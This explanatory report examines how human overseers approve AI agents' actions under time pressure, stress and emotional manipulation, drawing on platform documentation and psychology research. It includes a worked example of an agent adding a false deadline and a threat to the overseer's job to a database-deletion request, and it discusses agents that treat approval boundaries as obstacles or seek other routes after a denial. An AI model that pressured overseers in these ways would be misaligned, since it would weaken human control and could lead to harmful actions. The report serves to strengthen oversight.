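# Human overseers of AI deciding under time pressure and emotional manipulation

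## How people approve what AI agents do, and what pressure means

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, changing settings and sending messages. Some of these actions can't be undone, so most agent products pause the agent at certain points until a person agrees. The message asking for that agreement is an approval request, and the person who must approve, refuse or stop the action is the overseer. Much of the human control over AI agents depends on this exchange, which often lasts only seconds. The overseer may be calm and well informed, or may be dealing with an outage while reading a message worded to alarm them. In the second case, how well the safeguard works depends on how pressure affects human judgment and how readily people give in to an AI that presses them.

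### From proposed action to answer

*Permission policies*, Anthropic's documentation for a service that runs agents built on its Claude models, describes the approval sequence. The agent proposes a tool call, such as a shell command that installs software. Before the call runs, the surrounding software checks the policy for that tool to decide whether to allow the call, deny it or ask a person. If the policy is to ask, the session pauses and a person sees the waiting call, then allows or denies it, with an explanation if they like. The call runs only if they allow it. If they deny it, the agent is told of the refusal and any explanation, then carries on and may look for another way to do the task. The session waits indefinitely for an answer, so any deadline the overseer feels comes from outside events or the wording of the request.

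Approval is weakest when the overseer reads the request, because a request usually describes only the next action, and the text of an action can reveal very little about its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project folder, it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate. In another, where a configuration file defines the clean-up differently, the same command deletes the source code and its history. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harm that builds up over several steps. A user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient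 is on the approved list and the file name is unremarkable, so an overseer who sees only that request cannot tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

An overseer can also approve a whole plan. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the agent reads the files and writes out what it intends to do, and the software normally blocks edits until the person accepts. The person can accept and let an automated check review the actions that follow, accept but review each edit by hand, or keep planning, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A plan shows the purpose of the work, which a single command doesn't show. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), though some of that gap may reflect taste, since a person can dislike a safe plan. But one approval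 covers many later actions, and agents often change their plans as they work, as Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory.

Refusals also vary in scope. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They conclude that tools should let people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out an entire approach. Otherwise, an agent denied permission for one command may propose another to achieve the same goal.

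In escalation, an agent or an automated check passes a decision up to a person. When the agent escalates, it chooses when to ask and how to word the request, which gives it a chance to persuade, even without ill will. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which discusses OpenAI's coding agent Codex, observes that training an agent to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) distinguishes systems that ask the user to judge each case from systems that turn to the user after software has detected a violation. In the second kind, the automated check gives the overseer grounds for suspicion before they read the request.

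### What the major platforms ask today

Most products sort an agent's actions before anyone sees them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes this pattern, in which rules first forbid some actions, other rules then permit some of the rest, and a person decides on whatever remains. Where an action falls depends on whether someone can undo it and how much damage it could do.

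OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the agent Codex works by default in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine where it has no network access and can write only in the current workspace. It must ask for approval to go beyond these limits. Calls to outside tools always require approval if the tool is labeled "destructive". Requests go to the user unless the user chooses to send eligible ones to a reviewer agent. If that agent's review times out, the action does not run.

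Claude Code in its Manual mode asks before most file edits, shell commands and network connections. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user again. Google's agent in Android Studio, its programming environment for phone apps, asks before doing anything the user has not already approved. According to Google's *Manage agent permissions*, users can choose "Allow" for a single task or "Always allow" for trusted, repeated work, and granting a broad permission, such as writing files, also grants the related narrower ones.

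Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended towards one of two extremes, either prompting users very often or relying on an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. Since then, the trend has been towards automated review. Trębacz and colleagues report that, of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval, while 3 did under automated review. So some overseers now click through dull requests all day, while others are interrupted rarely, and mostly when something has gone wrong.

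### Four conditions that people call pressure

Time pressure means having, or believing one has, less time than the decision needs. A false deadline therefore works as well as a true one until somebody checks it. Time pressure makes decisions worse because the overseer checks less, reading the headline of the request but skipping the exact target and never opening the log. Practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues said that time pressure, trust and the importance of the task help determine how closely they look.

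A person can also be under acute stress without time pressure. Acute stress is the bodily and mental response to a threat or demand, and it lasts from minutes to hours. Because it is a state of the person, not a feature of the request, it can carry over from one task to the next. An engineer who has just left a bad incident call may still have a racing heart when answering a harmless question about log files. The likely harm is attention narrowing, in which the overseer notices a central cue, such as a red banner, but misses a peripheral one, such as the server's name. Laboratory findings on stress are more mixed than this suggests.

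Emotional arousal is strong feeling at the moment of choice, such as fear, guilt, pity or pride. Psychologists call thinking under its influence hot cognition, in contrast to cold, calm reasoning. It often comes with stress but does not require a threat, since flattery and sympathy can also cause it. It changes the question the overseer is answering from "Is this deletion safe?" to "Will they blame me?" or "Am I letting the team down?" An overseer with plenty of time can make this mistake as easily as one who has only a minute.

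Habituation is the fading of attention to a prompt that a person has seen many times. It looks like the opposite of pressure, because the habituated overseer is relaxed, unhurried and a little bored. They click before they read, and they lose perceptual vigilance, the alertness needed to notice one odd request among hundreds of ordinary ones. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, in which case software that turns repeated approvals into a standing permission makes the lapse permanent.

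Treating hurry, habituation and stress as one problem leads to bad remedies. Extra time helps a hurried overseer but not a habituated one. A flashing warning may get a habituated overseer's attention but frighten a stressed one. Cutting the number of prompts reduces habituation, but the remaining requests will more often be alarming, and the overseer will have had less practice at answering requests. The conditions also combine. Someone who has approved two hundred requests without reading them is poorly prepared to judge the next one if it arrives with a countdown.

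### Two ways to be wrong

An overseer can err by approving a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The first error is usually measured by the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful requests that reviewers approve. This rate is a poor guide by itself, because a reviewer who refuses everything scores a perfect 0%. Hossain and colleagues therefore pair it with the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless requests that reviewers approve. A reviewer who refuses everything also scores 0% on this measure, where 0% is the worst possible result.

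In one study, eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them harmful. With a conventional prompt, which briefly described the action, participants approved 55.0% of the harmful requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones. With the fullest screen, which showed the original instruction, the history and the combined effect of the action, both rates fell, to 24.2% and 85.8%. Participants also took longer, a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, which a real deadline might not allow. A reviewer who refused everything would have approved no harmful requests but would have got half the answers wrong.

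Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's performance when harm is rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but stops none of the harmful requests. Blanket refusal can also lead to harm. Trębacz and colleagues report that users worn down by restrictions switch to a mode with no enforced limits, or write standing rules so loose that they allow almost any command.

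Whether an overseer should approve a request depends on how likely it is to be harmful and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the chance that the request is harmful, *H* the loss from approving it if it is, and *D* the loss from refusing it if it is harmless. Approving has an expected loss of *pH* and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*, so approval makes sense only when *p* is below *D*/(*D* + *H*). If wrongly approving a deletion would be a hundred times as bad as needlessly refusing it, the overseer should approve only when the chance of harm is under about 1%. If an emergency makes refusal twenty-five times worse, the limit rises to 20%, so real urgency is a good reason to accept more risk.

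### One request, worded twice

Suppose an agent that looks after a shop's servers sends its overseer this message:

> This is a request to delete the database "orders_copy" on the server staging-2. The database is a copy of the orders database, made on 3 November for a test that has finished. Deleting it frees 400 GB. The deletion is permanent.

Now suppose that the agent sends the same text and goes on:

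> The disk will fill up at 14:30, eleven minutes from now, and the backup of live orders scheduled for then will fail. You are the approver on duty. If customers lose their orders because you hesitated, management will ask whether you are right for this job.

The addition contains four claims, three of which an overseer could check.

| Added claim | How to check it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
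| The disk will be full at 14:30 | Read the free space and how fast it is shrinking | The cost of waiting |
| The backup will then fail | See whether the backup writes to that disk, and whether it can run later | The cost of waiting |
| The reader is the approver on duty | Look at the rota | Who answers, not which answer is right |
| Management will doubt the reader's fitness | Nothing to look up; it is a prediction | The reader's own fears |

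If the claims about the disk and the backup hold up, they should raise *D*. The threat to the overseer's job does not, because it makes refusal worse for the overseer but not for the shop. Nothing in the addition lowers *p*. As with the neutral message, the overseer has to take the agent's word on whether "orders_copy" really is a copy, whether the test is over, whether some other program has started to rely on it, and whether a second copy exists. The name proves nothing, just as the text of the clean-up command proved nothing in the example from Wu and colleagues.

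Hossain and colleagues propose four principles for what a reviewer should see, which fit this case well. The screen should repeat the user's original instruction word for word. It should show the exact target as the software recorded it, rather than the agent's paraphrase. It should state the combined effect of the action and the steps that led up to it. It should also link each statement to evidence and mark any gaps. Here the evidence would include a record of when the database was created and from what, the time of the last connection to it, and a list of other backups. Eleven minutes is probably enough to look those up, but the urgent wording draws the overseer's attention to the deadline and the job, so they may never think to look.

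There are three competing answers to this problem. The first is to improve the overseers. Passi and Singh hold that people can intervene well only if they know the system, can see what it is doing and can control it, and if their employers give them time, training and authority. This will appeal to organisations with experienced staff whose judgment is hard to write down. The second is to decide by rules fixed beforehand. Security engineers and auditors have reason to prefer this, since a rule gives the same answer at any hour. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a version called a "behavioral envelope", a declared set of limits that software enforces without relying on the agent to follow them. The third is to pass routine approvals to automated checks. Anthropic and OpenAI both argue for this, and it suits developers who want to leave agents running for hours,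 although Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

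## What acute stress and time pressure do to judgment

The choice between these three answers depends partly on how pressure damages an overseer's judgment. A better screen may be enough if pressure makes people miss things, but if it makes them stop looking too early, they need more time or a rule that works without them. Psychologists have run many experiments on this, mostly with students, and the average effects are smaller and less consistent than stories of people panicking would suggest.

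### Attention narrowing

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal narrows the range of cues a person uses. The least relevant cues drop out first, which helps at moderate arousal because most of them are distractions. As arousal rises further, the person also loses cues the task needs, and performance falls. This happens sooner on tasks that depend on many cues than on simple ones. Mild alarm might make it easier to watch a single dial, but it would make it harder to compare a command with a log and the user's original instruction.

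One common way to test whether stress narrows attention is to give people a main task in the centre of view and a second one at the edge, such as reporting small lights, and then add a threat. If attention narrows, people still do the main task well but miss the lights. Another test is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Narrowed attention should make the word easier to ignore. Chajut and Algom reported this result in their 2003 paper "Selective attention improves under stress".

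Other experiments did not find this effect. Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions*, put 20 of their 40 participants through a fast-paced addition test in which any late or wrong answer set off an unpleasant noise. Afterwards the stressed group took 77 seconds to get through the conflicting colour words, and the rested group took 70. The stressed group was also slower at naming plain patches of colour, by about the same amount. The conflicting words added 30.0 seconds in one group and 29.4 in the other, so stress slowed these people down without making them easier to distract. On a related test, where people respond to a central symbol and ignore its neighbours, *Acute stress impacts reaction times in older but not in young adults* (2023) reports the age difference stated in its title.

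Most researchers now think that attention narrows according to priority more than position. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) describes the prevailing theory, in which stress directs limited mental resources towards whatever bears most directly on its source, and away from remembering other material or switching between rules. A rival theory holds that stress moves people from deliberate control to automatic reactions. A third, which *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017) applies to fraud, holds that arousal strengthens the processing of whatever is already salient or relevant to a person's goal.

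An overseer can miss a fact in the centre of the screen if the message has made something else the priority. Someone who has just read that the disk will fill up in eleven minutes will probably notice the figure for free space. They may miss the time of the last connection to "orders_copy" right beside it, although that is better evidence of whether the deletion is safe.

### What the pooled experiments found

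Shields and colleagues combined 51 studies with 2,486 participants in a meta-analysis. Experimenters stressed some participants, for example by having them give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in icy water, and then tested executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and to control their thoughts and actions. The table gives each result as *g*, the difference between the stressed and unstressed groups in standard deviations. A negative *g* means stress impaired performance. The middle column gives illustrative examples that do not come from the studies.

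| Ability | Example in reviewing a request | Effect of stress (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Keeping the user's instruction in mind while reading a log | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching from "How do we free space?" to "Is this really a copy?" | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Reading the target and ignoring the threat beside it | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
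| Response inhibition | Holding back a habitual click | +0.30 | 0.02 to 0.57 |

These effects are small. A *g* of −0.20 means that about 58% of unstressed people do better than the average stressed person, compared with 50% if stress had no effect.

Acute stress impaired working memory almost entirely on demanding tasks. The effect was *g* = −0.30 on tasks such as reporting whether a letter matches the one shown three places earlier, and −0.05 on easier tasks, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Checking a deletion against an instruction, a backup schedule and six earlier steps is much more demanding than remembering a server's name. This is a good reason to show the instruction on the screen, as Hossain and colleagues propose, instead of relying on the overseer to recall it.

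More severe stressors also did more harm, as did longer gaps between the start of the stress and the memory test. The effect of delay surprised Shields and colleagues, who had expected people to recover. It may not be real, because it faded once the analysis allowed for how carefully each study had screened its participants and controlled its conditions. If it is real, an engineer may be worse at a hard check half an hour after a bad incident call began than in its first minutes. The most careful studies found the most harm, and for a demanding memory task in a well-controlled experiment, the meta-analysis predicts a *g* of −0.52, more than twice the average.

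Roos and colleagues criticised this literature for loose concepts and methods. In their reply, Shields and Yonelinas (2018) defended their decisions as based on earlier research but agreed that the field needs more rigour. The pooled result for cognitive flexibility illustrates that need, since it rests on six studies with 280 participants in total. A later experiment, *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* (2023), found that stress briefly improved the kind of switching it should impair if the pooled result is right.

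### The dispute over inhibition

The inhibition results matter here because, if stress really helped people hold back an action, an alarming message would be less effective at pushing an overseer to act. Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected that Shields and colleagues had misclassified some of the tests. They had counted repeating a string of items in order as a test of cognitive inhibition, but Dang regards it as a memory test. Four other studies used the sustained attention to response task, in which people press a key for every digit except one. Dang considers withholding that keypress a clear case of response inhibition. Reclassifying those four studies accordingly reduces the estimated benefit of stress to response inhibition from 0.30 to 0.06, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.29.

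Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that performance on the disputed task correlates with performance on other tests of sustained attention but not with performance on classic tests of stopping. In this view, a mistake on the task means that the person's mind had wandered. In a reanalysis that supported this, stress lowered scores on the disputed task by 0.29 and on other tests of cognitive inhibition by 0.18, but raised scores on tests of response inhibition by 0.30.

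The first of these arguments is better than the second. The reanalysis groups tests by how stress affects them, and that grouping then determines what the effects of stress appear to be. The original grouping is also odd in one respect. The largest gain in its response inhibition group, 0.61, comes from Chajut and Algom's Stroop study, whose title presents it as evidence on selective attention. Shields and colleagues treat selective attention as cognitive inhibition, which they find that stress impairs. *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* (2025), a study of military parachutists, cites their meta-analysis as evidence that stress may improve selective attention, although the meta-analysis reports an average loss.

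Shields ends the reply by agreeing with Dang that stress's effect on inhibition is still an open question, so designers of an approval process can't count on stress to make people slower to click.

### From abilities to decisions

A person can lose a little working memory and still decide well, so Starcke and Brand (2016) pooled experiments on decisions under uncertainty, with 32 datasets and 1,829 participants. *Urban noise-induced stress and decision-making* (Ríos-Flórez, Parra Restrepo and Vivares-Serna, 2026) reports that stress made the choices riskier and less advantageous, with an effect of 0.26 standard deviations. However, *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* (Kluwe-Schiavon, Viola and colleagues, 2017) reports that the effect was significant only in tasks where chasing rewards and taking risks is a losing strategy.

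Starcke and Brand offered two explanations: stress may make large, immediate rewards more attractive compared with possible losses, or it may make people choose unsystematically, without going through all the options. The second should worry designers of approval screens more, because a request usually comes with buttons to approve or refuse but not one to look something up first, which is often the best option.

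Results vary so much between experiments on stress and risk that the average needs to be interpreted carefully. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists studies in which stress made men bolder and women more cautious, others in which it made men more cautious, and others that found no difference between the sexes. It also cites experiments in which stress had no effect on economic choices.

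### Choices that stress left alone

Robinson, Bond and Roiser (2015), in *The impact of threat of shock on the framing effect*, tested whether anxiety makes people more easily swayed by how a choice is worded. Their 83 participants repeatedly received a notional sum of money and chose between keeping a guaranteed part of it and gambling for all or nothing. The screen described the guaranteed option sometimes as money kept and sometimes as money lost. Keeping £2 out of £10 is the same as losing £8, but people take more risks to avoid a loss. In half of the blocks, participants were warned that an electric shock might come at any moment.

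The threat raised average anxiety ratings from 2 to 6 out of 10. Participants gambled 54% of the time when the options were worded as losing money and 37% when they were worded as keeping it. The threat did not change the size of that gap. A statistical model without a combined effect of threat and wording explained the choices 7.6 times better than a model with one. The only change in how people responded was that those under threat answered faster when the wording was about keeping money. Anxiety did not make people easier to sway with wording, but they were already easy to sway when calm, so the result is only partly reassuring for overseers.

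The same researchers also asked 36 people to choose between money now and money later, and again the threat made no difference. This kind of choice has a larger literature. Researchers describe a person's impatience with the formula

*SV* = *A*/(1 + *kD*),

where *SV* is what a delayed reward is worth to the person today, *A* is its amount, *D* is the delay and *k* is the person's rate of discounting. Someone who sees no difference between €20 now and €40 in thirty days has a *k* of 1/30 per day. A higher *k* means more impatience.

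A 2014 meta-analysis found that stress had a moderate to large effect in raising the discount rate, *k*. But Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues point out in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (2024) that only a minority of its 16 studies had put people under stress and compared them with an unstressed group. Others had used questionnaires, including some about adverse life experiences. People who have had hard lives may differ from others in many ways, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what ten minutes of stress does.

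Forbes and colleagues pooled only experiments that induced acute stress, which left 11 studies and 14 effects. The average effect was −0.18, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.20, where a positive number would mean more impatience. The data therefore rule out a large increase in impatience, but not a small one. The result did not depend on whether the stressor was physical or social, or whether the money was real. Forbes and colleagues also mention a recent replication that failed to confirm another popular idea, that stress makes people fall back on habit.

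Ríos-Flórez and colleagues published a further null result in August 2026. They played recorded street noise at 85 to 95 decibels to 56 students while 78 others worked in silence. Heart rates rose sharply in the noisy room, and the students there reported far more stress, but they did no worse at a card game that rewards people for learning to avoid risky decks, and they were no more impatient about money. The study is weaker evidence than it looks, because with groups of that size, a true effect of 0.26, the figure from Starcke and Brand, would show up only about a third of the time. In *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024) did find an effect on men, who chose fewer of the options that paid off in the long run after singing in front of others and holding a hand in cold water.

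The null results on framing and on delayed money are limited evidence about approvals, because participants had everything they needed on the screen, in a line or two, and only had to state a preference. An overseer has to find out what a command will do, which means keeping several facts in mind and noticing when one is missing. Stress could make people worse at this while leaving their preferences about the same, and the findings on demanding memory tasks suggest that it does.

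### Knowing when one is unsure

An overseer who has doubts can ask a colleague or open the log, so it matters whether overseers feel doubt when they should. Psychologists call the ability to judge one's own thinking metacognition. Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, measured it in students who differed in how strongly they react to stress. They first had 120 students give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of unsupportive judges, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the students' saliva. A year later they invited back nine students with a strong cortisol response, nine with a medium one and nine with a weak one.

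The students saw two brief displays of striped patches, said which display contained a patch with higher contrast, and rated their confidence. Halfway through, an experimenter came in and told them that "there was a problem with your responses". All three groups were right about 83% of the time and equally confident on average, but the strong reactors were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time for a weak reactor and about 68% for a strong reactor, where 50% would mean that confidence carried no information.

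If this carries over, stressed overseers would feel certain about the wrong requests, though they would feel no more certain overall and might make no more mistakes. A policy of "ask someone if you are unsure" would then fail when it was needed.

The evidence is thin, however. Reyes and colleagues studied 27 students and grouped them by their hormonal reaction instead of assigning them to stress or calm. Strong reactors may differ from weak ones in some other way that affects confidence. *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* (2020) avoids part of this problem by raising cortisol directly with a pill, and its finding is consistent with theirs. But taking a pill is different from receiving a stressful message, and the pooled results of Shields and colleagues suggest that stress and cortisol often affect thinking differently.

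### Hot cognition

Besides affecting how well people think, strong feeling can also change what they want. The psychologist Robert Abelson introduced the term hot cognition in the 1960s, and the economist George Loewenstein later described the hot-cold empathy gap. Calm people underestimate how differently they will act when they are frightened, angry or tempted, and people in the grip of a feeling underestimate how much it is driving them. An overseer who promises while calm to check every deletion may therefore misjudge what they will do under stress.

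Kluwe-Schiavon and colleagues argue that hot and cold thinking are better seen as two ends of one scale than as separate kinds, because mood, age and setting all change how "warm" a given task is. They also argue that people need some stress before they will put effort into a problem. This fits the bored overseer from the previous section better than any theory that treats emotion only as interference.

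Fraud is a useful comparison because swindlers deliberately use emotional arousal. In secret recordings of fraudulent sales calls, investigators heard callers create urgency by saying the product was in short supply, and excitement by talking of wealth. Kircanski and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of arousal in a laboratory with 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40. Participants played a rigged reaction game for small sums. In the exciting version, they lost about $5 early and then gradually won money back, to the sound of clapping or a cash register. In the upsetting version, they won early and then gradually lost, to the sound of booing or a buzzer. A third version involved little money and no sounds.

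After each round, participants looked for 30 seconds at an advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had classed as misleading. One greatly exaggerated how much fuel a car product would save. Participants then rated how much they believed the claim and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost didn't matter. Both kinds of arousal raised the intention to buy but had no detectable effect on belief.

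In the same way, an overseer might doubt a message saying the disk will fill up at 14:30 and still approve the deletion. Asking overseers afterwards whether they believed the message would not reveal that it had influenced them.

The main result covers only the roughly 60% of participants whose feelings changed as the experimenters intended, and the effect was weaker among the others. Selecting participants by their response undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who get upset over a rigged game may also be more receptive to advertisements. Participants also only said whether they would buy something, which is much easier than paying for it. Kircanski and colleagues cite a study of fraudulent emails (Wang and colleagues, 2012) that is closer to the approval request. People who attended to the emotional parts of the email put less effort into reading it, paid less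 attention to the signs of deception and were more likely to reply.

Emotions also differ in how they affect judgments of risk. In work by Lerner and colleagues (2003), anger made people more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them, and fear did the reverse. A frightening request can still be unsafe, because its effect depends largely on what the overseer fears, and the writer of the request chooses which danger to mention. For example, fear of deleting the wrong database is a reason to refuse, but fear of being blamed for a failed backup is a reason to approve.

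### A model of a hurried choice

Time pressure can damage a decision even when nobody feels stressed. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices between two options, explains how. It treats deciding as keeping a running total of evidence. Each moment adds a little, mostly pointing the right way but sometimes misleading, and the person answers as soon as the total reaches one of two boundaries. Let *v*, the drift, be the average rate at which evidence builds towards the right answer, and let *s* be the amount of random noise. Put the boundary for the right answer at +*a* and the boundary for the wrong one at −*a*. If the total starts at zero, the chance of a right answer is

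1/(1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²)).

A person in a hurry settles for less evidence, which in the model means the boundaries are closer together. With *v* and *s* both equal to 1, the answer is right 95% of the time when *a* is 1.5 and 73% of the time when *a* is 0.5. The average time to decide is (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²), so the hurried answer takes about a sixth as long, and trading accuracy for speed in this way is often reasonable when mistakes do little harm.

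Overseers rarely start from zero, though. Someone who has found almost every request harmless has good reason to lean towards approval before reading the next one. Let the boundary at −*a* now stand for "refuse" and the one at +*a* for "approve", and start the total 70% of the way from the first to the second, at *z* = 0.4*a*. When the request is harmful, the evidence drifts towards refusal at rate *v*, and the chance that the overseer approves anyway is

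(exp(2*v*(*a* + *z*)/*s*²) − 1)/(exp(4*va*/*s*²) − 1).

With the same values as before, the model gives these approval rates:

| Overseer | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, no lean | 5% | 95% |
| Hurried, no lean | 27% | 73% |
| Unhurried, leaning towards approval | 16% | 99% |
| Hurried, leaning towards approval | 48% | 87% |

The lean toward approval raises the unsafe approval rate by about 12 percentage points for an unhurried overseer and 21 points for a hurried one, because a total that starts close to "approve" needs only a little misleading evidence to reach it. These figures illustrate the mechanism. They were calculated from arbitrary values of *v*, *s*, *a* and *z* and have not been measured on approval requests.

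The model also helps to separate hurry from the failures of attention and memory that stress can cause. A person who misses relevant cues has a lower drift. If *v* drops to 0.5 while the boundaries stay wide, accuracy falls from 95% to 82% and the decision takes longer. The participants tested by Starcke and colleagues fit that pattern. After the stressful additions, they needed 70 seconds to connect a series of alternating numbers and letters, against 51 seconds for the rested group, and they made more mistakes. The study was small and its effects were many times the pooled averages, so their size is hard to believe, but the combination of slower work and more mistakes still suggests a problem other than haste.

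If the request contains no evidence about whether the action is safe, *v* is zero. The model then predicts that an overseer who starts 70% of the way to "approve" will approve 70% of the time, however long they take. Extra time helps only if the overseer uses it to find such evidence.

### From the laboratory to an approval prompt

Shields and colleagues graded the stressors in their meta-analysis from 0 to 4. Upsetting videos count as 0, doing a test while someone supposedly watches through a one-way mirror as 1, a competition with money at stake as 2, and the speech to unfriendly judges as 3. A 90-minute exposure to severe cold and an hour of treatment as a prisoner of war both count as 4.

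An office worker who reads that management will question their fitness for the job is probably around 1 or 2 on the scale. Each step down the scale was associated with about 0.13 less harm to working memory, so the two steps from the speech to the one-way mirror correspond to a reduction of 0.26, which is more than the average harm of 0.20. This comparison is rough because the studies also differed in other ways, but it suggests that one nasty sentence in a request does little to most people's working memory. An engineer on call during an outage, with two managers listening on the line, is in a situation much closer to the speech, so the pooled figures are a reasonable guide for that person. The results from parachute jumps and mock captivity don't apply to either the office worker or the engineer.

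Other findings carry over better to AI oversight because they never needed a strong stressor. In the shock experiment, the effect of wording appeared even when participants knew they were safe. Kircanski and colleagues produced arousal with a computer game and a few dollars, and a message about lost customers could easily produce as much. People don't have to be afraid to settle for less evidence when time is short, as long as they believe the deadline is real. The finding on confidence carries over only in part. People hear remarks at work like the one about a problem with the responses, but in the study it came during an eyesight test, and the difference in confidence was between kinds of people.

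In nearly all of this research, the participants had no special knowledge of the task and decided alone, without a machine recommending an answer. Real approvals involve such a recommendation, and an experienced engineer may recognise a bad command at a glance, at least in a system they know well.

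## Whether people under pressure give way to an AI

An agent that asks to delete a database is also recommending the deletion, so the overseer can adopt the agent's mistake as well as make their own. Psychologists use the term automation bias for accepting a machine's suggestion despite other evidence that it is wrong. This differs from reliance, which is how far a person moves towards the machine's answer, good or bad. Hurried people do worse alone, so it is sensible for them to rely more on a good system, but they may also stop catching its errors.

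An alarming approval request combines a deadline with a message that pushes for one answer. The closest experiments test these separately. Some rush people who are using an AI that is sometimes wrong, and others let people take their time with an AI that pleads or has a hidden aim.

### Pathologists and a ten-second clock

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. More than half had over 15 years' experience. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour, and direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, a countdown limited them to ten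 seconds per image. The AI was a working image-recognition program that was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

A standard measure of how far advice moves people is the weight of advice:

(*F* − *I*)/(*A* − *I*),

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's figure is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5. If the true figure is 18%, the pathologist has also crossed the 25% line, from a right answer to a wrong one.

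This number can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so Rosbach and colleagues used an adjusted version, |*F* − *I*|/(|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|), which can't. With the same initial estimate and advice, the two versions compare as follows:

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Adjusted version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (ignores the advice) | 0 | 0 |
| 30% (goes halfway) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% (adopts the advice) | 1 | 1 |
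| 45% (overshoots) | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 15% (moves away from the advice) | −0.25 | 0.17 |

On the adjusted version, the experts averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.017). But the difference is small. In the example, it would move the final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the adjusted version, which counts any change as reliance, even a change away from the advice. Hurried people probably give less consistent estimates, and that alone would raise their score. But Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression that accounts for direction, and the weight on the AI's figure was still higher with the countdown (0.48) than without it (0.41).

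They counted a case as automation bias when an expert's own estimate was on the right side of the 25% line, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the expert then switched to the AI's side. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates that experts made with the AI, or about 7%. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not make experts adopt wrong advice more often. It may have made their mistakes larger, since the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, adds that experts also moved further towards the AI in the hurried cases. With so few cases and such widely scattered errors, both differences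 could easily be chance.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates made with the AI, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The share must be higher among cases in which wrong advice contradicted a correct first estimate. But the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, and a pathologist who estimates 24% one day might well estimate 27% a fortnight later without any advice.

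The AI's advice also led experts to correct 29 wrong estimates, so at the 25% line it made slightly more decisions wrong than it corrected. Yet the average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Because approvals are yes-or-no decisions, a system that makes overseers' risk estimates more accurate on average could still lead them to make more wrong decisions.

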